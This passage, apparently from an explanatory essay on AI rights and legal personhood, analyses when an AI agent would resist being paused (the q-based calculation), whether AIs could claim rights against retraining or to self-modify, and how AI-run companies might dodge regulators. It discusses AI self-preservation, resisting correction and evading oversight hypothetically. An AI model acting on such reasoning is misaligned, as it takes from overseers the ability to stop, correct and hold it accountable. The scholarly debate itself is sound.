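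If *q* is 0.3, resisting is worth 0.7 to the agent, so it accepts a short pause that preserves 0.9 of its value but resists an indefinite pause that preserves only 0.5. If the agent lost a tenth of its remaining value with each month of waiting, it would accept a three-month pause, which leaves 0.73, but not a four-month pause, which leaves 0.66.

If there were a 25% chance that someone would wrongly delete the agent's record during the short pause, accepting the pause would be worth 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68, and the agent would resist instead. Kaal therefore thinks it matters who can stop an agent's record from being wrongly destroyed.

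In the same calculation, a developer could also get cooperation through better monitoring, without promising the agent anything. If monitoring raised *q* from 0.3 to 0.6, resisting would be worth only 0.4, and the agent would accept even the indefinite pause. But monitoring may work less well on more capable agents, so promises could become more useful as *q* falls.

There are two reasons not to rely on either. First, an agent with something urgent to finish has a low *d*, so the agents people most need to stop may be the most likely to resist. Second, an agent values its record only if its training or instructions lead it to. A spammer who runs thirty agents and can register more has little reason to give any of them a reputation worth protecting.

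### Suspension and deletion

Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) that AI rights are compatible with an off-switch. They distinguish an off-switch, which suspends a system and stores its weights and current state, from a kill-switch, which destroys it. They are answering the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Harari, Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark, who have all warned that rights could make it harder to shut down a dangerous AI.

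Alexander and Simon see no conflict if an AI system has only the kind of legal personality that a company has, because the state created the company and can dissolve it. But dissolving the company would not stop the software, as with a DAO.

The harder case is a future AI that the law recognises as a natural person, with rights like a human being's. Alexander and Simon suggest that such an AI would need some or all of several traits, including reasoning, autonomy, a lasting identity, consciousness and the ability to keep promises. They don't think any current system qualifies, and they take no position on whether anyone should build one that does.

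Alexander and Simon assume that such an AI would have a right to continued existence. They argue that suspension would not breach this right, because the system could resume exactly where it had stopped. Suspension would limit only the AI's liberty, which the law also restricts for people through quarantine, detention before trial and compulsory psychiatric treatment. A government could therefore require an off-switch in every such system, subject to regular safety reviews. They also argue that a suspended AI may lose less than a prisoner, who lives through the time in prison and never gets it back.

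This works well for a suspension that ends. But if reviews keep finding the AI dangerous, it could stay in storage for decades, and Kaal's analysis suggests that an agent expecting this might resist being switched off. Regular reviews would help only if the agent thought it had a real chance of release.

Suspending a dangerous agent also does not fix it. Its developer would normally want to retrain it, but Alexander and Simon suggest that a right to continued existence might include a right to a single identity "with both integrity and autonomy". An AI could argue that retraining violates this right. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and argues that AI systems need a legal right to modify themselves, because a system forced to hold certain values will only pretend to hold them. If the law accepted that, people could stop an agent but not correct it, and the agent could change itself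 in ways its developer had not approved.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes the underlying problem in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023). If people deny full rights to an AI that may be a person, they may seriously wrong it. If they grant those rights, deleting the AI might count as murder, and even a safety test that exposes it to invented situations might violate its rights. Alexander and Simon's distinction eases the problem of deletion but not of testing.

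### The case against AI rights

In *The Rights Monster* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre reject nearly all rights for AI. They argue that natural personhood rests on a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can have good and bad experiences. They think current AI systems probably lack consciousness because of how developers build them, and that any consciousness these systems did have would be the wrong kind, partly because a frontier system works more like a swarm than an individual.

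They also oppose giving AI the more limited legal personality of a company, because they expect one right to lead to others. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), Hoel writes that rights are for "freedom from control", so granting them to AI means losing control of it. Unlike a river, an AI system can campaign for more rights and make copies of itself. If each copy could vote, AI would soon outvote people.

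Hoel overstates the general point, since companies have many rights and governments still inspect, fine and dissolve them. But his point holds up better for Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because their contracts would reassure an AI only if they limited what its owner could do to it. The prediction that limited rights will grow is plausible but not certain. Companies in the United States have gained the right to spend money on elections, but not the right to vote.

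The more immediate danger Hoel and Aguirre describe is a company run entirely by AI, which they call a machine corporation. State bans on AI personhood would not stop one because they leave company law unchanged. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* that a draft bill to let AI agents manage companies has passed a legislative subcommittee in Delaware, where many large American companies register.

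Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of AI-run companies registered in the Marshall Islands and trading in America or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files court challenges, moves the company's assets to its sister companies and creates new companies to hold them. An AI-run company weighs the profit from breaking the law against only the likely fine, while a company run by people must also consider the chance that someone goes to prison. Prosecutors would also struggle to prove intent, since the evidence might be spread over millions of pages of an AI's reasoning. Developers are training some models to reason in forms that people find harder to read.

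Part of this scenario does not depend on AI having rights, since a human owner could already split a business among hundreds of companies. But the scenario still weakens Salib and Goldstein's comparison between AI and companies, because they want AI to have something to lose, and a group that can replace a dissolved company overnight loses very little.

Hoel and Aguirre would require every company to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and answers for what it does. They would register AI agents under a human supervisor, as Blycha and colleagues propose, and ban reasoning that people cannot read. Developers of opaque agents would bear more of the liability for harm. They also recommend that developers build "qualiaphobic" systems, with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that refusing them rights would wrong nobody.

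In the child-seat case, readable logs would help the manufacturer prove what the agent had done. If the agent were opaque, the manufacturer might recover more from the agent's developer than the shop owner's $15,000. Hoel and Aguirre acknowledge that they have not worked out how to stop people from accepting money to act as the accountable human, or how far one country could restrict companies formed in another. Collecting from a paid stand-in could be as hard as collecting from the shop owner, and the stand-in might know much less about the agent.

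The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre leads, has campaigned on the same side. In *Should AIs be people too?* (2026), its staff member Mark Brakel cites a June poll in which 77% of registered American voters wanted AI always to remain a tool under human control, while 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. Brakel adds that nobody knows whether taking an AI's money, or threatening to switch it off, would deter it as a fine or prison deters a person. This is a fair objection to any proposal that relies on punishing an AI, and also to Kaal's, unless tests can show that agents behave differently when they have a record to lose.

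### Rights that people can take back

Hoel and Aguirre respond to uncertainty about AI by withholding rights. Karsten Brensing reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*. The precautionary principle, used in environmental policy, allows governments to act against a serious danger before scientists are sure of it. Brensing applies it both to harm from uncontrolled AI and to the possibility that an AI has interests of its own. He thinks lawmakers should prepare a legal status for such systems before one is needed.

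Brensing mainly argues that as AI systems become more independent, the law will hold people responsible for decisions they did not really make. One of his examples is the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden fall in American share prices. Trading algorithms can worsen such falls by reacting to one another. But the law often holds people responsible for things they did not decide, as it does with the owners of oil tankers. Strict liability and insurance can compensate victims even when no one is to blame, so they might solve Brensing's problem without creating a new legal person.

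Brensing's proposal is more cautious than Salib and Goldstein's. An AI would run an operating company with a fixed purpose, inside a holding company that people control. Brensing separates legal agency, the ability to hold rights and duties, from moral status, which concerns what people owe to an AI for its own sake. The law could grant an AI legal agency on conditions and later withdraw it, whatever anyone concluded about its moral status.

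People would therefore keep the power to stop the AI, but the AI would have less reason to trust them. If the holding company can close the operating company whenever it likes, the AI's contracts give it little protection against its owner. Salib and Goldstein would say that a promise the owner can escape this way is not credible. Making the rights irrevocable would solve that problem but would bind people to a system that might turn out to be dangerous.

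A compromise would let people pause the AI immediately but require an independent decision before they deleted it or took its property. The AI would keep most of what Kaal thinks it needs to accept a pause, and nobody would have to win a court case before stopping it. This would require a tribunal that understood the technology and did not depend on the developer. That would be expensive for an ordinary marketing agent, which probably has no interests to protect.

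### Promises to retired models

Some users already object when a company retires an AI model. Brakel recounts that a campaign called "Save 4o" protested early in 2026 against OpenAI replacing GPT-4o, and that more than a hundred people attended a funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released, for at least as long as the company existed. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed, but did not commit to acting on those preferences. The promise about weights covers only storage, so Anthropic can still withdraw a model from use. This arrangement resembles Alexander and Simon's off-switch, though Anthropic adopted it voluntarily.

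Anthropic's promise to preserve the model does much less for an individual agent than for the model itself. It does not cover the instructions, memory and history of posts that distinguish the shop owner's agent. If the owner deletes them, the agent's record is gone, and the preserved model can't restore the agent.

It is also unclear who could enforce the promise. The model cannot sue, and a court would probably treat the announcement as a company policy, not a contract. A customer who had relied on it might have a claim, and a consumer protection agency might treat a false public statement as deceptive, but neither could recover weights that the company had deleted. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its creditors would have a strong incentive to sell the weights, and the promise lasts only as long as the company. For now, the main protection is that employees and users would be angry if Anthropic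 broke its word.

A developer that wanted to be bound could make the promise to an independent trustee, in a contract that paid for storage and let the trustee go to court before any deletion. This would require no change in the legal status of AI, and the developer could still switch the model off at any time. But a second copy of the weights would give thieves another target, so it might be better for the trustee to have a right to inspect the developer's copy than to keep its own. The contract would also need an exception for a model too dangerous to store, and someone other than the developer would have to decide when it applied.
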